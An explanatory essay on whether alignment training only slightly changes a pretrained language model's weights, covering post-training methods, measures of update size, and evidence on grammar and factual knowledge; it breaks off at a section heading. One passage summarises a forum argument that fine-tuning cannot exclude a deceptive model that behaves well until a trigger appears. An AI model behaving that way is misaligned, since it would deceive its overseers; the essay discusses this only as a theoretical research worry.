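# Is alignment a small change to a pre-trained language model? The low-measure claim and its evidence

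## What is being claimed, and what does "low measure" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set by training the network in several stages. The low-measure claim about alignment is that a model gets its facts and its command of language in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, and that the later training that makes it helpful and well behaved moves the weights only within a tiny part of the space of possible weights.

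Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, seven billion weights fix a point in a space with seven billion dimensions, which researchers call parameter space. Every possible setting of the weights is one point in this space, and training moves the model from point to point. A training stage's update is the weights after the stage minus the weights before it, and it has a length and a direction.

### From raw text to an assistant

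In pre-training, a model predicts each next token in a vast body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real text more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt is the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but they differ in form.

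Post-training means all training after pre-training, whatever its purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete training sequence, for a model with 32 billion weights. The model was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion tokens of selected material (maths, code, question answering) and another 100 billion that included many long documents. This took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine days, much of it spent on trial runs with different settings.

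Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

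Ouyang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Since no formula can score "a helpful reply", they had labelers rank alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then used a further 31,000 prompts to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. This result suggested that base models are capable of more than they readily show.

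Two later methods change where the training signal comes from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of answers labelled to show which one people preferred, using a simple loss function that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a variant of RLHF in which a program replaces the reward model. For example, the model gets a fixed reward if its final answer to a maths problem is correct, and no reward otherwise. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and verifiable rewards as teaching judgment.

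The line between pre-training and post-training has blurred now that many developers insert a stage between them called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that is longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pre-training, and more specialised in its data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in their midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models such as GLM-5 are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long-context material in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. The resulting model is still called a base model. Counting midtraining as pre-training makes the low-measure claim easier to satisfy,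 because alignment has less left to change in a base model that has already practised following instructions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known precursor of the claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is roughly one of the many styles of text that a base model can produce. Zhou, Liu and colleagues inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. They tested this by fine-tuning on 1,000 curated examples.

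Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is about where abilities come from and how many examples alignment needs. Its wording does not mention weights, and later readers added the idea that they barely move. That idea may be true, but it does not follow from the hypothesis, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) also criticize the wording in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, pointing out that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". As a result, supporters offered different kinds of evidence (few examples, few adjustable weights, or a clever prompt with no training), while critics took the hypothesis to predict that a model's scores stop rising after a little fine-tuning. The critics showed that scores keep rising on many tasks, but both sides could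 be right about their own version of the hypothesis.

The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues against the corollary because it is the more concrete target. A base model has learned from text by both honest and dishonest people, so it gives some probability to both kinds of writer. A small set of good answers is equally consistent with an honest writer and with a deceptive one who behaves impeccably until some trigger appears, so the post argues that fine-tuning on those answers cannot rule out the deceptive writer. This worry is theoretical, and the post contains no experiment in which a fine-tuned model behaves that way. The post also correctly notes that "sufficiently" tuned has no agreed meaning. A model that responds safely to 80% of sensitive requests may count as a success in a study of style and as a failure in a study of safety.

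### Origin, size and selection

People who say that alignment is a small change tend to run together three claims:

- Origin: the model's facts and its command of language come from pre-training.
- Size: post-training changes the weights only a little.
- Selection: alignment picks among behaviours that the base model already has, and makes some of them more frequent.

Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose a developer invents a ten-digit code and fine-tunes a model until it recites the code on request. The update can be very small, so the size claim holds. But the code came from post-training, and the base model would have guessed it only about once in ten billion tries. The other two claims therefore fail for this code.

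In the reverse case, a model's weights move a long way while all its knowledge and behaviours stay the same. This is possible because the hidden units within a layer have no essential order. Shuffling them, together with the weights attached to them, gives a network that computes exactly the same function from a distant point in parameter space. No developer trains a model this way, but the example shows that neither the origin claim nor the selection claim implies anything about how far the weights move.

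The origin claim and the selection claim can also each be true without the other. Reinforcement learning on maths problems may lead a model to chain steps together in a way the base model never did, without teaching it any new facts or grammar. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of what pre-training must supply, takes the view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly sharpens lines of reasoning the base model already has, but that prolonged training can expand them. Where training expands them, the selection claim is false but the origin claim still holds. The reverse can happen when a developer fine-tunes a weak base model on worked solutions from a stronger model and then applies reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning may only select among abilities the model already has, but those abilities came from fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

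The claims are logically independent but may still be related in practice. *Physics of Language Models* also describes a model that was pre-trained only on error-free maths solutions and did not learn to correct errors. Post-training did not teach it this skill, even when all the weights were fine-tuned, unless fine-tuning lasted about as long as pre-training. If this holds generally, adding a skill missing from pre-training takes a lot of training, and post-training seems to need little because developers mostly use it for things the base model can nearly do already. This link between a skill's origin and the size of the change is empirical and needs to be tested for each skill.

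Lambert accepts something close to the selection claim but not the superficial alignment hypothesis. He describes post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because reinforcement learning on maths can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the elicitation view to remain correct only for lighter post-training, as developers of frontier models use more and more computation for reinforcement learning.

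A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense the base model already has every behaviour, including the ten-digit code, and the selection claim is empty. To give the claim content, a defender of selection must specify how often the base model has to show a behaviour for it to count as already present, such as once in a hundred answers or once in a million.

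### Alignment training and task adaptation

The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues used it for training a model to act as the user intends, which they described as being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group (mostly their labelers and researchers), not to human values in any broader sense. Alignment training in this sense is the part of post-training meant to make a model follow instructions and behave as its developers intend.

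Much of the research on small changes to models is about task adaptation rather than alignment, meaning training or prompting that raises a model's score on a particular task, very often school mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured performance on maths, translation and instruction following. They say in a footnote that they write "adapted" where others might write "aligned", to avoid confusion with the literature on AI safety, and they keep "alignment" in the name of the hypothesis only for historical reasons. Even *LIMA* is mostly about the form of good answers, since just 13 of its 1,000 training examples contain a toxic or malevolent request.

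The distinction depends on the purpose of the training and how researchers judge the result, and has little to do with the algorithm. A single round of SFT can include both refusals of dangerous requests and solutions to algebra problems. Researchers judge task adaptation by an average, such as the share of maths problems solved, so a model that fails one problem in ten may still be excellent. Safety depends heavily on rare cases, and a model that gives dangerous help in one conversation out of ten thousand may be unfit for release despite its excellent average. So a finding that a tiny change is enough to score 90% on a maths test is, at most, indirect evidence about alignment in the sense of values and safety.

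### Five yardsticks of smallness

The size claim needs a unit. Researchers use at least five, and a change that is small by one can be large by another.

**Relative update size** is the length of the update divided by the length of the original weights, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If training changes every weight by 1% of its value, the relative update size is 0.01. Some researchers instead report the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, which can make the change look smaller. For example, when the update is at right angles to the original weights, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative update size of about 0.14.

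**The number of adjustable values** is how many numbers training may change freely. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, changes each weight matrix only by the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Aligner* (2023) taught a 7-billion-weight model the form of good answers with 42,000 adjustable values in total. This count doesn't reflect how far the values move, and the product of two thin matrices can still alter every entry of the large one.

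"Low measure" refers to **volume or probability**. In mathematics, measure is the general term for the size of a set, and a set has low measure when it fills a very small share of some larger set. A single model is a point with no volume, so the claim needs a set of models, and authors choose different sets. One choice is the ball of all points no further from the base model than the aligned model is. Another is the neighbourhood of a model within which behaviour stays nearly the same, whose size is called local volume. *POSER vs Tyche*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, estimates local volume by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the behaviour changes; a large change for a given amount of noise means a low local volume. A third choice is the set of models that do better than the base model on some task. Solution density is the share of random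 changes to the weights that improve performance on the task by a stated margin.

**Description length** counts bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and compare that length with and without access to a pre-trained model. In symbols, for a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

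The program's length includes any data it uses to fine-tune the model and any changed weights it loads, but not the code of standard Python libraries. No one can compute the true minimum length, so researchers report the length of the shortest program they have found, which is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a number of bits below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

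**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares models' outputs rather than their weights. For two probability distributions P and Q over answers, it is the sum over all answers of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

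This last yardstick differs from the others in that developers often build smallness into the training itself. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the PPO stage of RLHF includes a penalty for KL divergence from the SFT model, with a coefficient β that sets its strength. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this trade-off between reward and penalty. The ideal trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

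π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model (here the SFT model), r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, and this is the selection claim in mathematical form.

If good answers earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every good answer by e^10, about 22,000, before rescaling. If the reference model gives good answers once in a thousand tries, the ideal trained model gives them 96% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats per answer. If the reference model gives them once in a billion tries, the ideal trained model gives them only about once in 45,000. So the penalty lets training make a rare behaviour normal, but it keeps a practically absent behaviour very rare. The formula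 describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. This KL is measured from the SFT model, so it doesn't include whatever SFT changed.

An ordinary fine-tuning run can be large by one yardstick and small by another. Suppose a developer fine-tunes all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model on a thousand examples. All seven billion values are adjustable, so by that count the change is as large as it could be, and the update takes about 14 gigabytes to store at 16 bits per weight. But anyone with the base model and the training script can rebuild the same update from the thousand examples, which are a few megabytes of text, so its description length is tiny.

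### Why low measure comes almost for free

Of the five yardsticks, volume gives by far the most dramatic figures, and the figures deserve suspicion. The volume of a ball with radius r in D dimensions is r^D times a constant that depends only on D. Divide by the volume of a larger ball with radius R, and the constant cancels. The small ball fills a share of

(r/R)^D

of the large one. Halving the radius leaves half of a line, a quarter of a disc and an eighth of an ordinary sphere, and each further dimension halves the share again.

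Take a model with D = 7 billion weights. Let R be the length of its weight vector, and suppose post-training moved the model by 5% of that length, so that r/R = 0.05. The ball around the base model that contains the aligned model then fills about 10^(-9.1 billion) of the larger ball. This tiny share gives little support to the low-measure claim, because the share is also tiny for changes nobody would call small. If a training stage moved the weights by 99% of their length, the ball would still fill only about 10^(-31 million) of the larger one. Even a radius one part in a million shorter than R gives a share of only about 10^(-3,040). To keep half the volume, the radius can shrink by no more than about one part in ten billion.

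The condition that an update lies in a low-dimensional subspace is even easier to satisfy. Any subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space has volume zero, just as a flat sheet has no volume in a room. The set of models that LoRA can reach with thin matrices has volume zero, but so does the set a developer can reach by freezing one weight out of seven billion and training the rest without restriction. Every update, including the whole of pre-training, also lies on the straight line between its start and its end, which is one-dimensional. A low-dimensional subspace is interesting only if somebody chose it before training, without knowing where training would go, and then found a good model inside it. This is the idea behind intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning's performance.

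So in high dimension, alignment stays within a set of low measure almost automatically, as would nearly any training, good or bad, large or small. The claim is informative only when it makes a comparison, and a few comparisons are useful.

One useful comparison is with pre-training. If the alignment update is much shorter than the pre-training update by the same distance measure, that is a real difference between the stages, and it can be stated without an exponent in the billions. Another comparison is with random change. Researchers could repeatedly add noise of the same length as the alignment update to the base model and count how often the result improves. If one draw in a hundred did as well as training, good models would be common near the base model, however small the neighbourhood. But if none in a billion did, training would have found something rare, and the update's short length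 would be little evidence of how easy it was to find. Volume as a share of all parameter space cannot distinguish these cases.

A third comparison is with other kinds of training from the same starting point. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares related models in four families, block by block (a block is one of the repeated units stacked inside the network). Post-training changed every tensor (array of weights), but corresponding blocks kept a cosine similarity above 0.99. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was made by continuing to pre-train a Qwen2.5 base model on more data, did not stay that close. Both changes are negligible by volume but differ by cosine, so the result is some evidence about post-training in particular. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because the paper's own explanation is that continued pre-training moves a model further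 away when there is enough of it. Part of the difference may therefore come from how long each kind of training lasted, and a fair test would hold the amount of training equal.

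## Do facts and language ability come from pre-training?

Researchers can test the origin claim without measuring any weights. They save copies of a model at intervals during pre-training (checkpoints), run the same benchmark on each copy, and note when the score rises. Then they run it on the finished base model and its post-trained version. If nearly all of the rise comes before post-training, the claim holds for whatever the benchmark covers. These benchmarks mostly cover grammar, facts and reasoning, so they can show where a model's knowledge comes from, but not where it gets its values or its habit of refusing dangerous requests.

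### When grammar appears

The usual grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one breaks a rule, as in "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" A model gets a point when it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the other. Guessing would score 50%. The test doesn't require the model to follow instructions, so it works on base models too and is suitable for comparing stages of training.

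In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, on BLiMP and a similar grammar test. Over a pre-training run of about 300 billion tokens, grammar scores levelled off at around 4 billion, a little over 1% of the way through. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and everyday reasoning started to rise later and kept rising. Networks with random, untrained weights already scored above chance on the grammar tests, so only the improvement over those initial scores is evidence of learning.

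A much longer training run gives a similar result. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose main pre-training stage covered about 4 trillion tokens. Scores on BLiMP jumped at around 10 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the main stage. This figure is approximate because each checkpoint had seen roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were several times higher.

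Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than writing a good one, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also had each checkpoint continue openings such as "Alice was" and "Once upon", and used a second model to grade the results. The checkpoints began to produce well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training. Performance on school maths and on questions about science and everyday situations followed a different, later course. Both teams studied the timing of grammar as one part of their work comparing language models with human brain activity.

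OLMo-2 7B also learned French and Chinese grammar, but later and more slowly than English. Its developers trained it mostly on English text, with some text in other languages. The network, the algorithm and the stage of training were the same for all three languages, so the most likely cause of the delay is that the training data contained less French and Chinese.

Something similar happens within English. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt BLiMP with words of controlled rarity, down to words that occur less than once in six million. Seven base models scored only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the rarest words than on the common ones. They had apparently learned most of the rules in a form general enough to apply to words they had rarely seen. But on one set of passive sentences, six of the models scored 14 points lower on average. Recognizing that "Splicers weren't readjusted"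 is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not requires knowing that "flounce" takes no object, which can't be worked out from a general rule. This knowledge resembles a fact about the world because it depends on having seen the particular word.

Part of the fall comes from the test sentences. Three native English speakers judged a sample of the pairs. On the sentence types where the models' scores had fallen, the speakers' accuracy when they gave an answer fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest. They gave no answer about a third of the time. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the fall in the models' scores shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

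### What post-training does to grammar

Post-training usually changes a model's score on grammar tests. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and post-trained models from six open families, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Their test had 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages, all on agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. For the largest model in each family, average accuracy fell from 81.85% before post-training to 78.32% after.

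Gemma 4 31B's score fell the most. It got 14.5% of the pairs wrong that its base model had got right, while the reverse happened for only 2.9%. After post-training, it preferred "Many details remains to be worked out" to the version with "remain". It would be surprising if a current model had lost a rule that OLMo-2 7B learned in the first fraction of a percent of its training, and the lower score has at least two other explanations.

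One explanation is that Chen and Jumelet scored base models on the bare sentences and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from a reply, so their comparison changes both the weights and the input. The other is that post-training changes what the probability of a sentence measures. In a base model, it reflects how likely such a sentence is in ordinary text. Post-training shifts probabilities towards what a helpful assistant would write, and an assistant is unlikely to write an isolated sentence about splicers, whether or not it is grammatical. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the 101-language exam, acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how best to test instruction-tuned models on sentence pairs.

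White and Arase scored the same models on their English test in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the bare sentences, compared them again after adding a line in front that said the sentence was grammatically acceptable, and asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable, measuring how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Gemma 4 31B's score on the bare sentences fell from 77.4% to 58.9%, which is not far above guessing. With the added line, it fell less, from 80.0% to 66.2%. When they asked it directly, its score rose from 81.1% to 88.3%, the highest of any model they tested, so the model had not lost its English grammar.

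The table shows some of their results alongside those of Chen and Jumelet, who asked models which of two sentences was correct. Each cell gives the base model's accuracy, then the post-trained model's. The scores based on probability are the ones measured without an added line.

| Model | Test | Scored by probability | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | English (White and Arase) | 77.4% → 58.9% | 81.1% → 88.3% |
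| Llama 3.1 70B | English (White and Arase) | 75.3% → 76.4% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | English (White and Arase) | 76.6% → 75.2% | 85.9% → 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 101 languages (Chen and Jumelet) | 85.6% → 76.1% | 84.4% → 82.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 101 languages (Chen and Jumelet) | 83.5% → 82.4% | 81.9% → 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 101 languages (Chen and Jumelet) | 80.9% → 79.2% | 54.5% → 57.3% |

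White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowers scores measured by probability, but in their own figures Llama 3.1 70B's score rises slightly. Asking the models directly doesn't always reverse the loss. All three models improved in English when asked directly, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 did a little worse across 101 languages, so some of the damage outside English may be real.

Chen and Jumelet's analysis of individual sentence pairs supports the same conclusion. Gemma 4 mostly lost pairs where the base model had only a weak preference for the correct sentence. Among pairs where the base model's preference was equally strong, the odds of losing one were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least text on the web than in those with the most.

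They also express each loss as a share of what the base model had to lose:

(base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%).

Gemma 3 27B, for example, lost 3.0 points in English and 7.9 in Hebrew, or 6% and 19% of its above-chance accuracy. Averaged over languages, the share lost ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, to 30.9% for Gemma 4, so post-training does not inevitably cause a large loss. The cause of the larger losses is unknown because the developers have not disclosed their training recipes in enough detail, and the model families also differ in architecture and chat template.

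*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measures how similar the circuits for subject–verb agreement are across languages. A circuit is the set of internal components that carries out a particular computation. In five pairs of older models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, instruction tuning changed this similarity only modestly and in no consistent direction. This fits the idea that agreement is in place before post-training. But because the study compares languages with each other, it would not detect a change that instruction tuning made in the same way to every language's circuits.

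The claim that grammatical ability comes from pre-training is well supported. The ability appears very early in pre-training, and post-training improves results mainly when testers ask the model questions in words, which instruction tuning teaches it to answer. The stronger claim that post-training leaves grammar unchanged is doubtful, especially for languages the model handled poorly before post-training.

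### How many facts fit in the weights

Facts are harder to learn than grammar. Nearly every English sentence gives some evidence about subject-verb agreement, but a minor composer's birthplace may appear in only a handful of documents. To store such facts, a model needs training text that contains them and enough capacity to hold them, and researchers have quantified that capacity.

A 2024 part of the series *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. Because nobody knows how much information ordinary text contains, they used controlled datasets of artificial facts, each with the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). For example, if an invented person's birthplace is equally likely to be any of 1,024 cities, a model that has learned it has stored 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. Dividing the total number of bits the model has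 learned by its number of weights gives its capacity per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even when each weight is compressed to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. They also report that capacity depends on training time, architecture and data quality. Capacity rose considerably when they put a website name such as wikipedia.org in front of each training document, because the models learned which sites were rich in knowledge.

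*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the size of closed models, reviews other estimates of capacity. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per weight. They separated memorisation of particular training data from general learning, so their figure measures memorised data and need not exactly match an estimate based on usable facts. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, even if training went through the facts 100 times.

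A model's capacity limits how many facts it can store but doesn't show when it learned them, so we also need to compare capacity with the amount of text at each training stage. A capacity of fourteen billion bits is 1.75 gigabytes. A thousand fine-tuning examples come to a few megabytes, so even if every letter in them were new and unpredictable, they could fill only about 0.2% of that capacity. When fine-tuning uses so little text, arithmetic is almost enough to show that the model's facts come from pre-training. The same argument fails for a stage as large as Olmo 3's midtraining, whose 100 billion tokens amount to hundreds of gigabytes of text and contain enough new facts to fill the model many times over.

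### Factual scores before and after post-training

A direct test is to ask base and post-trained models the same factual questions. In *Chinese SimpleQA*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) built an exam of 3,000 short questions in Chinese, each with a single answer that does not change over time. They discarded any question that four powerful models could all answer, so the exam concentrates on less familiar facts. Most models scored significantly lower after supervised fine-tuning or RLHF than their base versions did. Scores fell most in the Baichuan2 family, by 47% for the model with 7 billion weights and 28% for the one with 13 billion.

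If post-training were an important source of facts, scores should have gone up, so the result supports the origin claim. Whether the models also lost facts is less clear, and the reason lies in how He and colleagues computed the score. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score (called an F-score) combines the share of all questions answered correctly, C, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, A:

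F = 2 × C × A / (C + A).

Suppose a base model attempts every question and gets 30% right, so C, A and F are all 30%. Now suppose post-training makes the model decline half of the questions at random. C drops to 15% and A stays at 30%, so F falls by a third, to 20%, although the model has lost no facts.

Finished models do differ in caution like this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 27.4% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1.4%. Claude was right more often when it answered (63.6% against 60.1%) but had a lower F-score (53.5 against 59.7). He and colleagues do not state in their text how many questions the Baichuan2 models declined before and after post-training, so the drop in those models' scores could reflect a loss of facts, more caution or both.

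Another of their experiments suggests that scoring a single answer per question underestimates how many facts a model has learned. They asked several models 50 of the questions, 100 times each. Accuracy rose as the best answer was picked from more attempts, then levelled off. A model can evidently produce some correct answers that it does not give every time. If post-training makes the wrong answer a little more likely on such questions, the score will drop and users will see more wrong answers, even though the fact is still in the weights.

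The exam scores also provide indirect evidence about where facts come from. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the F-score rose from 12.0 for the model with 1.5 billion weights to 27.9 at 7 billion and 50.2 at 72 billion. Developers usually give models in the same family similar post-training, so the differences in score are hard to explain by post-training. They are consistent with the number of weights limiting how many facts a model can store.

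When He and colleagues gave the models relevant web pages to consult, the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. The small model mostly lacked the facts, and it could use them well enough when given them.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now spend far more computation on post-training. The effect could be reversed in current models, particularly if a developer includes a lot of factual text in the later stages of training.

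### The stage or the text?

One objection to the origin claim is that a model can also learn facts after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction, adjusts the same weights, and can draw on the same capacity. Suppose a developer trains a finished chat model on ten thousand differently worded articles about an invented earthquake. In the capacity experiments, models stored made-up facts through ordinary training, and there is no obvious reason why this would stop working on a chat model. The new facts might displace old ones if the model is near its capacity, but the model would still have learned them after pre-training.

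Developers also add knowledge late on purpose, as in the continued pre-training used to make Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. This is a counterexample to the claim that facts and language ability come from pre-training, if "pre-training" means only the first stage. The claim still holds if the term also covers any later training on a large body of text, but only because the definition is broader.

It is better to attribute language ability and broad factual knowledge to training on a large amount of varied text than to the pre-training stage itself, though developers normally supply most of that text in pre-training. If the stage itself mattered, a hundred billion tokens of new material would add few facts when they came after pre-training. If the text is what matters, they should add many, and a thousand examples of good answers should add few even if a developer included them in pre-training.

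Several of the results above vary the training text within a single stage, and they support the second version. OLMo-2 7B was slower to learn the languages that were scarce in its training data. Before any post-training, the models that Chen and Jumelet tested averaged 97.85% on the languages with the most web text and 65.31% on those with the least. The amount of web text is only a proxy for the amount of training text, since none of the developers has released its training data, and the scarcest languages also have fewer test sentences.

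A model's knowledge of facts also varies with the text it is trained on. On the questions about Chinese culture, OpenAI's GPT-4 had an F-score of 25.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k had 61.8. The gap was much smaller on natural science, where GPT-4 had 50.6 and Doubao had 70.4. The natural explanation is that Doubao was trained on more Chinese material, although that material could have come at any stage of training.

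The same seems to hold for skills. In *Physics of Language Models*, a model pre-trained on data without errors could learn to correct errors afterwards, but only with a comparable amount of training.

Under the restated claim, where a model's knowledge comes from depends partly on how developers choose to use post-training. If they train a base model on a few thousand well-written answers, nearly all of the model's facts will have come from pre-training. If they instead move billions of tokens of textbooks, code or company documents into the later stages, the same base model will gain some of its facts there.

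## How far do the weights move in post-training?

Anyone can check the size claim for an open model by subtracting the base model's weights from those of its post-trained version. Most of the models that researchers have compared this way are general assistants trained for many purposes at once, so the measurements cover alignment training but can't isolate the part of it that concerns values and safety.

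### Base models and their assistants

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* covers eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, only 2 small tensors out of 339 are identical in both versions, and in Llama 3.1 8B none of the 291 are. But the changes are small. The average relative update size ranges from 0.6% for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, and six of the eight models are below 5%, which fits the cosine similarities above 0.99 mentioned in Section 1.

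Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured thirteen pairs of released models. Each pair consists of a base model and either its assistant version or a code or maths specialist produced from it by continued pre-training. The table gives the relative update size for selected models from both studies.

| Base model → later model | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* | Altaf |
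|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 → Instruct | 0.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Instruct | – | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Instruct | 1.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Instruct | 4.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Instruct | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 8B → post-trained | – | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B → Instruct | 11.0% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B → post-trained | – | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Instruct | 15.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Coder | 36% | 92% |
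| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Math | 47% | 156% |

The two studies report different figures for every pair they both measured. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, this is probably because they averaged over different tensors. Each block of this model has seven large weight matrices and five small tensors. The block-level study averages all twelve equally, while Altaf averages only the seven matrices. If the small tensors barely move, an average of 7.8% over the seven matrices becomes about 4.5% over all twelve tensors, which is the figure in the table.

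That explanation isn't enough for the specialists. The block-level study gives Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B an average cosine of 0.70 with its base, and two sets of weights of equal length at that angle are about 77% of their length apart, not 36%. The study may have used a second formula for the specialists. Another of its experiments uses a "symmetric" ratio, and dividing by the sum of both lengths instead of the base model's length would roughly halve the result. Altaf's figures are probably the better guide to how far the specialists moved. Some averages in the block-level study's appendix also differ from those in its main text (1.6% instead of 0.6% for Mistral, 12.2% instead of 15.6% for Llama 3.2 1B), so its figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

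The weights of older releases sometimes moved much further. The same study puts the update at 14% for Mistral 7B v0.1, from 2023, and at 61% for the first Gemma 2B, from early 2024, against 4.9% for Gemma 2 2B a few months later. For Llama, the size of the update hardly changed between 2023 and 2024 (5.2% for Llama 2 7B, 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B). The 61% is an exception to the rule that assistants stay close to their base models if the developers started from the published base model, but OLMo 2 shows that we can't assume they did.

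### One stage at a time

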